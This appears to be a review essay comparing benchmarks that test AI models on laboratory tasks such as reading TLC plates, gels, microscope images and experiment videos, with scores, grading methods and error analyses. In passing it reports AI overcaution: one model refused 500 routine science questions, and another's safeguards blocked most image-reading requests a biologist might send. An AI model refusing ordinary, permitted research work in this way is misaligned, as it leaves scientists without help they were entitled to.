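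Some images show normal work, and the question writers were told not to build a question just because a picture looked odd. This removes one of the clues in ProtocolQA, where something has always gone wrong. But the guidelines' example of a good TLC question asks how to interpret the "spot abnormality" on a plate, which reveals that something is abnormal. The guidelines also require cues that are reasonably easy to see, so LabOPBench is a weak test of whether a model can notice faint ones.

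The writers could not normally treat a colour change or cloudiness as proof that a reaction had finished. One sample item tests this directly by requiring the model to decide whether appearance alone is enough and how to check. Appearance can mislead, as in Barrington's palladium reaction, where the colour stopped changing before the reaction had finished.

### From a plate to a decision

In one published case, a TLC plate shows an unsatisfactory pattern of spots. Too much sample is one possible cause, so the first step is to check whether the starting spots are too large or too concentrated. If they look normal, the solvent is a more likely cause.

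The expert judged that the starting spots were normal and that the solvent had the wrong polarity. Polarity is roughly how unevenly electric charge is spread within a molecule. On an ordinary silica plate, a more polar solvent usually carries compounds further, so they can all end up near the top if the solvent is too polar, or near the start if it is not polar enough. The next step is to adjust the solvent mixture and run another plate.

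The model misread the plate. It described the starting spots as faulty and gave too much sample as the cause. Overloading does spoil many plates, so the explanation was chemically reasonable, and someone reading it without seeing the plate might well accept it. The chemist would then dilute the sample, run it in the same solvent and probably get much the same pattern.

In another case, a chemist wanted to analyse a mixture of solid and liquid by LC-MS, which separates compounds and then weighs their molecules. The expert would take some of both while stirring, then dissolve the sample in methanol. The model proposed removing the solid and analysing only the clear liquid. Keeping solids out of an instrument is usually good advice, but here removing the solid would have discarded part of what the chemist wanted to measure.

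### Grading an open answer

Each question in the partial release of *LabOPBench* comes with four written answers, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A 3-point answer gives the right judgement, the reason for it and any necessary action. A 2-point answer gives the right judgement but leaves out something important. An answer with the wrong core judgement or an unsafe recommendation scores 0.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, match each response to these answers and may award half points. For N questions with scores sᵢ, the overall score from one grader is

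score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ (3 × N),

and the published figure averages the two graders. Four answers worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points would therefore give 50%.

The two AI graders never see the images and are also among the eight models tested. To check them, two experts regraded about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. The experts' average scores in each category differed from the AI graders' by less than 1.5 percentage points. On individual answers, the two experts' scores differed by an average of 0.33 points out of 3. The experts used the same written answer key as the AI graders, so the check shows that the AI graders applied the key much as people would, but not that the key was right.

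The instructions require one main cause and one best solution. This stops a model from listing every possible fault, but it also rules out a sensible reply such as "probably the solvent, but try a diluted sample if that doesn't help."

### Scores with the right and wrong images

Five undergraduates and five people at PhD level answered a subset of 100 synthesis questions without reference works or AI. Li and colleagues also gave the models those 100 questions with the wrong images, taken from other questions of the same type.

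| | All 756 questions | Subset of 100 | Subset with wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 43.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.6% | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.2% | 39.0% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 39.6% | 37.8% | 19.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.5% | 34.5% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.8% | 35.4% | 20.6% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 28.8% | 26.9% | 13.9% |
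| PhD level, average | – | 45.9% | – |
| Undergraduates, average | – | 31.0% | – |

The PhD group's lead over Claude is small, at 0.9 points with GPT-5.5 as the grader and 3.6 with Gemini. One member of the group scored 40.8%, below both leading models. Training clearly made a difference, though, since the lowest PhD-level score was above the highest undergraduate score of 34.4%.

TLC was among the models' weaker subjects. Qwen3.6-Plus scored highest on the 201 TLC questions, at 36.0%, and Claude scored 35.0%. By contrast, Claude scored 86% on 14 questions about experimental notes.

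With the wrong images, the average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models were evidently using the images, but this comparison does not measure the effect of removing them. A wrong image misleads a model that trusts it, so part of the drop comes from false information, not just missing information. Scores might have been higher with no image.

### What the errors were

Two experts examined 266 answers that had not earned full marks, all from the three leading models. They attributed 40% of the errors to misreading or overlooking evidence and 36% to decisions that conflicted with the evidence. The first category is therefore broader than perception error. Only about 5% of the errors came from treating something normal as a fault.

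These percentages exclude the 107 of 266 answers (40%) in which the experts found no clear error. Some of these were probably just incomplete, and others may have been reasonable answers that the key did not include. The published counts do not separate the two.

### Science Edge Evaluation

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related skill, deciding which conclusion a set of results supports. The test, SEE, has 1,116 questions on chemistry, biology and materials science, drawn from published papers and experts' own data. The images include spectra, gels and microscope pictures. Each question has one accepted answer, which may be a set of options, a short phrase or a number. The test gives no partial credit and has no expert baseline.

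In the current version, from November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon came first of 28 models with 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 41.3%. If Astra's 12-point lead over GPT-5.5 carried over to LabOPBench, Astra would comfortably beat the PhD group.

Refusals distort some of the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.6%, but it refused 500 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. It answered 342 of the other 616 correctly, or 55.5%. This doesn't show that it matches Gemini, since the questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

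SEE includes a proper control with the images removed, which lowered the models' scores by 14.5 points on average. Gemini 4 Argon still scored 31.4%, while Astra scored 19.9%, partly because Astra declined to answer 48% of the questions on the grounds that the image was missing. Gemini did so less than 1% of the time. Declining is safer in practice, even though it lowers the score.

Misreading fine visual detail was the most common main error, accounting for about a third of errors in the typical model. The share was 37% for GPT-5.5, 24% for Astra and 19% for Gemini 4 Argon, whose most common problem was inconsistent reasoning. As models get better at reading images, a larger share of their remaining errors seems to come from how they use the evidence.

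### The small gain from tools

Han and colleagues also let eleven models use tools. Ten could search the web and run code, for example to enlarge an image or measure a peak. Gemini 4 Argon could only search, and its score rose from 54.9% to 56.1%, the highest in the test.

That gain is 13 questions, and little of it can be traced to searching. Gemini corrected 58 answers and got 45 wrong that it had previously got right, but reviewers thought searching had played a real part in only four of the corrections and one of the new mistakes. Most of the changes were probably ordinary variation between runs.

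Astra gained one question overall, with 53 answers changed from wrong to right and 52 from right to wrong. Here the reviewers gave tools a much larger role, judging that they contributed to 42 of the corrections and 20 of the mistakes. The remaining changes were mostly mistakes, 32 compared with 11 corrections. Either tools also caused mistakes that the reviewers could not trace to them, or the reviewers gave tools too much credit for the corrections.

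The model that gained 1.2 points could not crop or measure images, and nobody tested specialised scientific software, so the small gain does not imply that tools are useless for reading laboratory images. Weaker models gained more. Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-5.5 from 41.3% to 48.9%, though differences between the test set-ups may explain some of these gains. The results suggest that web search supplies little of what the best models still lack. Across all eleven models, nearly half of the mistakes attributed to tools came from combining the new information badly with the experiment's own results, for instance by trusting a search result over the data in the question.

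### Twenty decisions from laboratory records

Gamow Labs, a company that builds tests and data for AI in biology, studied the larger decision of which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 cases from drug discovery and genomics. (FutureHouse's LAB-Bench is a different test.) For each case, the agents received the records a laboratory had at one moment, but not its interpretation or decision. The answer key has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per case, based on what the laboratory decided.

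GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. With one run per case and only 20 cases, each score could easily be six or seven points off. The agents met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying something, but only 21% of those that involved choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one case, a compound that kills cells also set off strong early activity in a signalling pathway. The records did not show whether that activity caused the deaths or accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second.

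Reilly and colleagues then selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave Astra a one-sentence hint for each. The hint for the cell-death case was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Astra's score on that case rose from 20% to 75%. With the hints, Astra got the main decision right in all five cases, although in one its total score rose only from 35% to 40%.

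Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably use it. The cell-death case supports this, since most agents had already designed the right experiment. But each hint came from someone who knew the answer, and it pointed to what mattered, much as a ProtocolQA writer does by describing a failed result. Knowing what matters is a large part of an experienced scientist's judgement. The evidence is also thin, because each case had only one hinted run and there were no repeat runs without the hint to show how often Astra would have changed its answer anyway. Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks for partners, so it has a commercial interest in showing a gap that better data could close.

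### When several answers are defensible

One chemist with the bad TLC plate might change the solvent straight away, while another might run a diluted sample first, because it takes a few minutes and rules out one explanation. Both could defend their choice, but if the answer key lists only one, the other chemist will lose marks.

LabOPBench excludes questions with unresolved ambiguity and asks question writers to record acceptable alternative answers. But graders must treat the answer key as authoritative. A response that names a different fault from the key can earn at most 1 point out of 3, however sensible it sounds, unless the key explicitly treats the two faults as equivalent.

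A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose 30% of the questions have two equally good answers, the key accepts one, and the other earns 1 point. A perfect chemist who picks between them at random would lose

0.30 × 0.5 × ⅔ = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. The PhD group fell 54 points short of a perfect score, so a narrow key is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They may also have left out details needed for full marks, or met techniques they seldom use. It would help to know whether they agreed with one another when they disagreed with the key. If four of the five had given the same "wrong" answer, the key would be the more likely culprit.

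SEE largely avoids the problem by asking questions with a single checkable answer. This makes marking very consistent, and two AI graders disagreed on only one of 1,111 answers. But it also means SEE leaves out most decisions about what to do next, where scientists have the most room to differ.

The problem is most serious in LabBench, because a laboratory's decision may reflect its budget, the chemicals it had in stock or one person's preference. Singhal, writing about Benchling's test, says that writing a rubric includes separating such idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning. In LabBench, no agent met 64% of the criteria about choosing or ranking. The agents may share a real weakness, or some of those criteria may record choices that another good laboratory would not have made.

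Reilly and colleagues offer the hints as evidence that their criteria are reasonable. The hints show that a model can reach the laboratory's answer, but a hint could steer a model towards one of two equally good options. The laboratory's choice looks clearly better in some cases. In one, the laboratory chose a DNA sample whose fragments were mostly of similar size, while every agent chose a sample with a slightly larger typical size and many large, uncut pieces.

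An answer key can instead use what the laboratory later found out. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) does this for 52 problems. The model designs its own experiments, and a second AI system returns results based on the laboratory's real records. The model can take a different route from the original scientists and still score well if it gathers good evidence for the right conclusion. In some tasks, the correct conclusion is that the question can't be settled within the available budget. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average, 45.0 out of 100, though a task scores zero if the model misses any essential point. Claude Opus 5.5's most common decision error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. The agents that put the cause-or-bystander experiment second made a similar mistake.

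This kind of answer key requires a record of outcomes, and many bench decisions have no such record. A chemist who changes the solvent and gets a clean plate seldom checks whether diluting the sample would also have worked.

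## VIALS: reading unpolished laboratory images

Many decisions at the bench depend on simple visual readings, such as which band on a gel is darkest or how many colonies grew on a plate. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether vision-language models can make such readings from the kinds of images biologists see at work. The two best models averaged only 26.5%.

Each of the 161 tasks in VIALS consists of one or more images and a question with a short free-text answer, such as a number, a name or a ranking. The 31 people who wrote and reviewed the tasks worked only within their own specialities. Most had doctoral training, and about three-quarters had spent more than six years as researchers in industry.

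| Type of image | What it shows | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetic tree | How species are related | 23 | 43.5% |
| Plasmid map | The parts of a small, usually circular piece of DNA | 21 | 38.1% |
| Flow cytometry plot | Cells measured one at a time in a laser beam | 23 | 33.3% |
| Protein structure | A protein's shape and what binds to it | 21 | 33.3% |
| Molecular structure | The atoms and bonds of a small molecule | 20 | 31.7% |
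| Blot or gel | Molecules separated into bands | 23 | 30.4% |
| Cell counting | Cells, colonies and similar objects | 23 | 21.7% |

Another seven tasks use other images, such as the family trees that geneticists draw.

Lau and colleagues wanted messy images instead of polished figures. Some of the images are unpublished experimental data, others come from open-access papers, and contributors made some of the blots, trees and plasmid maps with software. More than half of the tasks (85) use trees, plasmid maps, molecules or proteins, which biologists normally see as computer drawings. Only the blots and cell images, used in 46 tasks, mainly show physical samples. A VIALS score therefore mostly reflects how well a model reads computer drawings, and only partly how well it would judge a plate or a flask.

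The images are still more realistic than those in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge. Lau and colleagues had specialists rate tasks from both tests without knowing which test each task came from. They thought 63% of the VIALS images looked like professional work, compared with 22% of those from Humanity's Last Exam.

### Right once and right every time

Lau and colleagues ran ten models three times on every task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for first at 26.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 24.4%. Each model was right in all three runs on fewer than 17% of the tasks, and the best were right at least once on only about 40%.

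A small example shows how these three figures relate. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks three times each. It is right all three times on 3 tasks, twice on 2, once on 3, and never on the other 12. It gives 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 right answers out of 60, so its average is 27%. It is right at least once on 8 of the 20 tasks (40%) and every time on 3 (15%).

Someone who asks the model a single question cannot tell whether it is one of those 3, and the models' confidence ratings help little. When Lau and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, most were more accurate on answers they rated 4 or 5, typically by 6 to 20 percentage points. But even those answers were right at most 30% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave more than 96% of its answers a 4 or 5.

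Lau and colleagues could not score Claude Fable 5, a strong model, because its safeguards blocked most of the requests. A biologist with similar questions would probably have received the same refusals. VIALS also came out before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so 26.5% is out of date as a measure of the best models.

### Counting cells and colonies

The models scored lowest on counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best with 21.7%, or 15 correct answers out of 69 (23 tasks, each run three times). Muse Spark 1.2 got only 2 out of 69, although it led on plasmid maps and had no such difficulty with protein structures.

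When a task involves separate objects, an answer that is off by one is marked wrong unless the experts have set an acceptable range. In one task, the model had to count the outlined cells that lay wholly inside a picture. Six did, and two more touched the edge. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly left out those two, but it counted only five of the six and got no credit.

That seems fair, because a person can easily count to six. It makes less sense for a plate with 200 colonies, where a biologist would seldom care about a difference of one. Without an acceptable range, a model that answered 199 would score the same as one that answered 60. The 21.7% therefore measures how often models got the count right, but not how far off they were.

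### Seven types of error

Lau and colleagues sorted the errors into seven types. A task counts once for each model that got it wrong in at least one run.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | Counting five outlined cells instead of six | 41.8% | 28.2–41.8% |
| Choosing the wrong value or feature | Calling two bands equal when one is 5% stronger | 14.2% | 12.9–26.3% |
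| Overlooking evidence | Finding blood vessels in one tissue picture but missing those in another | 15.6% | 12.0–20.7% |
| Misreading a diagram's conventions | Choosing a cutting site on a plasmid map that would slice off part of the wanted piece | 14.2% | 14.0–21.8% |
| Faulty calculation | Leaving a small group of atoms out of a molecule's mass | 6.4% | 3.8–10.7% |
| Misapplying a scientific principle | Treating a water-repelling contact as an electrical one | 3.5% | 2.3–6.4% |
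| Inventing a finding | Listing three real hydrogen bonds and three that do not exist | 4.3% | 0–4.3% |

The first four types make up 83% to 93% of each model's errors. Lau and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is usually reading and interpreting the image, and that calculation and scientific principles cause far fewer errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, did this sorting without seeing the images. It had the question, the correct answer, and the tested model's wrong answer and reasoning. These showed that a count was wrong, but often not whether the tested model had failed to see an object or had decided not to count it.

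Its instructions are a bigger problem. They describe the first four types largely as gaps in knowledge. Miscounting, for example, is defined as not knowing which objects count under the rules of the experiment, and overlooking evidence as not knowing what a competent biologist would look for. The instructions also tell the classifier to avoid generic labels such as "raw perception". Errors from poor perception and errors from not knowing what to count could therefore end up in the same category.

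So the 83–93% figure does not measure perception errors, because those by definition exclude missing knowledge. For the same reason, the 2.3–6.4% figure for misapplied principles probably understates how often missing scientific knowledge contributed to errors.

Some individual cases are clearer. GPT-5.6 Sol's count of five looks like a perception error, because the model applied the rule about edges correctly. When GLM-4.6V had to find the features on a plasmid map that were at least 600 DNA letters long, it relied on the typical length of one kind of feature instead of measuring it on the map, so better perception might not have helped.

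### MicroVQA's earlier count of errors

*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier set of microscopy questions, which Asadi and colleagues later ran without images. The questions ask what an image shows, what might explain it, or which experiment should come next. Three biomedical experts reviewed 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and sorted the errors themselves, spending at least 45 minutes on each answer.

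They attributed half of the errors to perception, 30% to missing knowledge, 13% to overgeneralising and 7% to other mistakes. Overgeneralising included applying a broad principle without regard to the context. With only 30 answers from one model, the true share of perception errors could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Even experts can find it hard to tell whether a model's error comes from perception or expectation. In one electron microscope image, Claude identified some small dark objects as ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. They were stress granules, clumps that form in stressed cells. Ribosomes tend to be smaller and more regular, with lower contrast. Burgess and colleagues classed this as a perception error, but suggested that the model may have favoured ribosomes because they are so common in the literature.

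The way the team made the questions probably raised the share of perception errors. Twelve biologists wrote questions with long answers, and a language model turned them into multiple choice. GPT-4o scored 93% on an early version without seeing the images. So Burgess and colleagues had AI models answer each question and explain how they did it, then rewrite the question and its wrong options to block any shortcut. The rewriting lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 from 81.6% to 52.8%, still the best of any model they tested. Random guessing would score 22.0%.

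The rewriting removed questions that models could answer from the text, so the remaining mistakes were more likely to involve the image. But GPT-5.1 still scored well above chance when Asadi and colleagues left the images out, so the rewriting did not remove every shortcut.

Burgess and colleagues also point to the small differences in score between large and small models. A small model often has the same image-processing part as its larger relative but a smaller language part, so if it does almost as well, language is probably not what limits both models. Qwen's small model scored slightly higher than its large one, at 48.8% against 47.5%. But the smaller Gemini and VILA models scored four to six points lower than their larger relatives, so the argument is only moderately strong.

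### Whether experts find the tasks straightforward

Lau and colleagues write that scientists with the right background find the VIALS tasks straightforward. If so, 26.5% is a very poor score. At least one other expert answered each task without seeing the original answer. These attempts could have tested the claim, but Lau and colleagues don't report a score for them, so VIALS has no expert baseline.

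The attempts took 16 minutes on average, including the time to write a detailed justification. The tasks may be well within a specialist's abilities, but many probably take more than a glance to answer. One flow cytometry task requires calculating the difference between the highest and lowest yields of a type of immune cell, after subtracting the background and rescaling to 100,000 events. The answer is 989, to the nearest whole cell. An immunologist may find each step easy but could still make a mistake in one of them.

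Lau and colleagues also say that scientists can do the tasks by eye, without software, but the two bands in the table of errors are a counterexample. The answer key ranks one above the other because densitometry, which measures how dark a band is, showed a 5% difference. Few people could see that by eye, and many biologists would call it a tie, since blots are fairly rough measurements. Four of the ten models answered that it was a tie and got the task wrong.

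The way reviewers chose the tasks complicates any comparison with experts, because they kept a task only if the independent experts agreed with the original answer or reached a consensus in a later review. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes from the answer key. Lau and colleagues cite an audit in which FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the biology and chemistry tasks in Humanity's Last Exam had untrustworthy answers.

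However, keeping only the tasks on which experts agree also makes experts look better. Suppose contributors draft 200 tasks, and second experts agree with them on 160. Dropping the other 40 raises the second experts' score from 80% to 100% without any change in their skill. If a model scores 30% on the 160 tasks and 20% on the 40, its score rises only from 28% to 30%, so its gap with the experts grows from 52 points to 70.

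The actual rule was looser than this, because experts could resolve their disagreements afterwards. A task could stay in the test even if one expert had first got it wrong. New experts might therefore score well below 100%, especially if they were marked as strictly as the models.

In tests by Burgess and colleagues, people averaged 50.3% on MicroVQA, slightly below o1. They scored 52.7% on the questions about understanding an image, so the low average did not come only from the questions about explanations and new experiments. Burgess and colleagues point out that biologists specialise, and an image that is routine for one may be unfamiliar to another. VIALS used specialists in the relevant field, who would probably do better.

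Requiring agreement also removes contested judgements, such as whether a faint band is real or background. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and noise make many interpretations in research much harder. But the filter makes the models' low scores more convincing, because a wrong answer on VIALS is less likely to be a reasonable minority view than one on the Virology Capabilities Test, where individual virologists seldom matched the answer key.

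### Letting models measure the image

In a second experiment, Lau and colleagues let seven of the models write and run code. The models could crop, enlarge and measure an image before answering, but had no internet access.

| Model | Image only | With code | Cost per attempt, image only | Cost per attempt, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | $0.07 | $0.92 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | $0.24 | $0.68 |
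| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | $0.01 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 49.1% | $0.04 | $0.27 |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.8% | $0.05 | $0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 35.2% | $0.02 | $0.72 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | less than $0.01 | $0.01 |

With these gains, Claude Opus 5 went from solving about a quarter of the tasks to solving almost two-thirds. The software that ran the model also affected the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1% with OpenAI's Codex but only 40.4% with OpenCode, the program used for the other models in the table.

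Lau and colleagues nevertheless treat the scores without tools as the main result. They argue that scientists can read these images quickly by eye, and that tools greatly increase the amount of text a model has to process. The extra text matters to a company screening 100,000 images, which would pay about $92,000 to have Opus 5 read them with code and $6,500 without. But a biologist who wants help with one blot would do better to judge the models by their scores with tools, because 92 cents is very little compared with the cost of 16 minutes of a specialist's time.

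The improvement suggests that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed but could not pick out the right details by looking once. Lau and colleagues call this a perception gap. But some of the gain may have come from extra reasoning and checking, because the models did far more work on each task when they could run code.

Tools barely helped the best models on Science Edge Evaluation. The type of question probably explains much of the difference from VIALS. Many VIALS tasks require counting objects and measuring distances, which code does well, but code is less useful for deciding which conclusion the evidence supports.

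### BioBasicsBench

Newer models have improved quickly on similar material. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built around figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that scientists encounter in everyday work.

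OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). The material includes gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. The model has to interpret the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. Judging the evidence involves some of the uncertainty that VIALS leaves out.

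GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement of 23 percentage points within a few months suggests that current models may also score well above the August results on VIALS. These percentages are not comparable with VIALS scores, because VIALS gives no partial credit.

OpenAI cautions that a higher score does not make a model reliable in the laboratory, and says Astra still needs to improve at reading images, checking controls and considering the experiment's context. DeepTech describes two of Astra's failures. One involved colony PCR, which biologists use to find a bacterial colony with the DNA they want. Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands on the gel, but matched them to the wrong experiments and chose the wrong colony.

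The other failure was in counting colonies. Astra missed some colonies and marked some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, so the error in the total can understate the number of mistakes. For example, if there were 100 colonies, missing 8 and adding 20 false ones would be 28 mistakes, but the total would be 112, only 12% too high.

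AI Scientists' Last Exam, a test released two days after BioBasicsBench, gave seven models control of real equipment. The models proposed recipes for chemical solutions and other experiments, automated laboratories carried them out, and the models used the measurements to decide what to try next. In some runs, the equipment began dispensing the wrong volumes partway through, and nobody told the model. DeepTech reports that the models got back to their target in 12 of the 20 runs where the error had a real effect.

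In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a clearly different result and concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the final round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency, but attributed it to instability or noise and never recovered. Noticing that something is wrong is often the hard part for a beginner, but neither model dealt with the problem well.

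## ExpVid and LabProc: following experiments on video

A video of a student lowering a chromatography plate into the jar might show whether the solvent pool was too deep, which a photograph of the blank plate cannot. Video records the order of the steps, how long each one took, how the person handled the equipment, and how the sample changed. People often want to see these things when they learn a technique, and novices in Active Site's trial favoured YouTube.

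A multimodal model usually receives a sequence of still frames that software has selected from a video, not the full video. In *CREOLab*, for example, Goto and Hasebe (2026) cut each video into six-second pieces and gave most of their models seven frames from each. At about one frame per second, a quick press on a pipette can easily fall between two frames.

### ExpVid's three levels

*ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 390 videos from the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, a peer-reviewed journal that publishes filmed, narrated protocols. The videos, 30 from each of 13 disciplines, mostly show practical work in biology, chemistry and medicine. The 7,800 questions fall into three levels.

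Level 1 uses clips of about eight seconds, with four-option questions about which tool, material, quantity or action appears. Level 2 uses stages of about 48 seconds, with questions about the order of steps. Level 3 uses the whole video, usually about eight minutes, and the model fills in blanks in statements about what the experiment found and why it matters.

| Level | Task | Best model | GPT-5 | Undergraduates |
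|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise the tool | 53.1% | 51.6% | 17.5% |
| 1 | Recognise the material | 50.7% | 37.8% | 15.9% |
| 1 | Read the quantity | 73.2% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| 1 | Recognise the action | 80.8% | 71.9% | 55.5% |
| 2 | Put the steps in order | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| 2 | List the steps shown | 66.9% | 66.9% | 31.2% |
| 2 | Find the missing step | 27.2% | 26.8% | 45.6% |
| 2 | Predict the next step | 51.8% | 51.8% | 21.8% |
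| 3 | Analyse the results | 55.4% | 55.4% | – |
| 3 | Draw wider conclusions | 57.4% | 57.4% | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average at level 1 (60.2%), and GPT-5 had the best averages at levels 2 (57.5%) and 3 (56.4%).

Most scores are simple percentages of correct answers, but listing the steps earns partial credit. The score is the overlap between the model's list, A, and the correct list, B:

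J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If a clip shows four steps and the model lists three of them plus one that never happened, the two lists together contain five distinct steps and share three. The score is therefore 3/5, or 60%.

For questions at the first two levels, a language model took tools, actions and steps from the narration and wrote plausible wrong options. Experts then checked that the answer was visible in the clip. For level 3, GPT-5 summarised the paper that accompanied each video, and experts with PhD-level training wrote the questions. Each question took from about 20 minutes to more than an hour.

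### The missing step

The leading models scored higher on average than the people tested, and Xu and colleagues write that the models clearly outperform people. But those people were 15 undergraduates with no specialist training. On tools and materials, the undergraduates scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the wrong options must have looked more convincing to them than the right ones. Outscoring them doesn't take much skill, and no specialists took the test.

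Finding a missing step is the exception, with the undergraduates scoring 45.6% and no model scoring above 27.2%. If a typical list has four or five steps, guessing would score 20–25%, so the models may have had almost no ability to do this. This task is also the closest in ExpVid to troubleshooting, since many experiments fail when somebody leaves something out.

One reason may be that models rely on what usually happens. Xu and colleagues looked at questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in its ordinary mode but got wrong when it reasoned at length first. When reasoning at length, the model often worked out the most logical procedure instead of following what the video showed. This made little difference to its average scores, but it is a problem in a system meant to catch mistakes, because a mistake is a departure from the logical procedure.

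Xu and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash without any frames. Its scores fell on every task in the first two levels, and it could no longer predict the next step. It could still put some steps in order from general knowledge of how experiments go, so the 85–87% on that task partly reflects knowledge a model could get from text.

GPT-5's score at level 3 is harder to interpret. GPT-5 may have seen the published papers in training, and it wrote the summaries that experts worked from. Xu and colleagues cut closing slides, figures and data analysis from some of the videos so that models could not copy the conclusions. But footage of someone treating cells with a drug doesn't show how the cells responded. A model may have used the video mainly to identify the experiment, then filled in the blanks from what it knew about the field. When models were given no frames, accuracy at this level fell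 nearly to zero, which fits that explanation and real visual reasoning equally well. Xu and colleagues discuss this control for smaller open models, not for GPT-5.

The videos are also much tidier than everyday laboratory work. A journal that teaches protocols films skilled people from an angle that shows their hands, and edits out the waiting. ExpVid can therefore test whether a model follows a procedure that goes well, but it shows little of what failure looks like.

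### LabProc's six tests

*ExpVid* mixes questions that require seeing motion with questions that can be answered from one good frame. *LabProc and Tacit* (2026) tries to separate the two. Its benchmark, LabProc, has six tasks, ordered so that a written description becomes less and less useful. The first version covers only the purification of organic compounds, using videos from YouTube.

The easiest task for a vision-language model is to name the physical state in a single frame, from ten choices. Three other tasks are to spot an error in a transition between states, put moments in order, and tell states apart visually. In the matching task, the model sees three clips and decides which of the first two matches the third. All three show the same nominal state, so the model has to compare how things move rather than name the state. The sixth task, putting moments from within a single state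 in order, is not in the first version of the benchmark, according to the code page, *labproc-tacit*.

Suppose three clips show liquid draining from a funnel, steadily in two and slowing to a drip in the third. The caption "liquid draining from a funnel" fits all three, so a model that reduces each clip to that caption loses the only useful difference between them.

This is roughly what *LabProc and Tacit* means by a gap between visual and textual priors. A prior is what a model expects before it sees the evidence. Vision-language models have learned a lot from text about which objects and stages belong together, which helps whenever the answer is a named object or stage. They seem to have learned less about how laboratory materials move, which people seldom describe in detail.

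### Tacit against Claude Opus

To measure the gap, the same project released Tacit, a model that works only from video. It starts from V-JEPA 2.1, a Meta model trained on more than a million hours of general video. The LabProc team trained part of it further on laboratory videos, which took 28 minutes on one chip and cost about $1.30. Tacit turns each clip into 1,024 numbers rather than words, and a simple classifier can then use those numbers to choose an answer.

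The model's page, *Tacit*, compares it with Claude Opus and with the version of V-JEPA that had no extra training.

| Task | Chance | V-JEPA 2.1 | Tacit | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the state in one frame | 10% | 16.2% | 31.2% | 72.2% |
| Spot a transition error, with text | 25% | 75.3% | 76.1% | 82.4% |
| Put two moments in order | 50% | 43.9% | 58.7% | 67.0% |
| Tell states apart | 50% | 50.2% | 57.8% | 73.9% |
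| Match clips by motion, hard set | 50% | 60.9% | 69.6% | 67.4% |
| Match clips by motion, strictest set | 50% | 60.6% | 66.7% | 57.6% |

Claude leads by 41 points on single frames and by 6 to 16 points on the next three tasks. Tacit leads by 9 points on the strictest matching set, although *LabProc and Tacit* estimates that Claude is about a thousand times Tacit's size.

That reversal is the most interesting result, but it probably rests on very few clips. The three scores on the strictest set are consistent with 20, 22 and 19 right answers out of 33, so Tacit may lead Claude by only three answers. The scores on the hard set are consistent with 46 questions and a lead of one answer. Someone guessing on 33 two-choice questions would often score nine percentage points above or below 50%, so luck could explain both Claude's score and Tacit's lead. Claude's large advantage on single frames clearly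 shrinks when only motion is left, but it would take a bigger test to show whether a small video model is better on motion alone.

Tacit's extra training also had a cost. It taught the model to treat clips of the same state as alike, which helps with naming the state but hides how far along it is. The LabProc team measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares a model's ordering with the true one:

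τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

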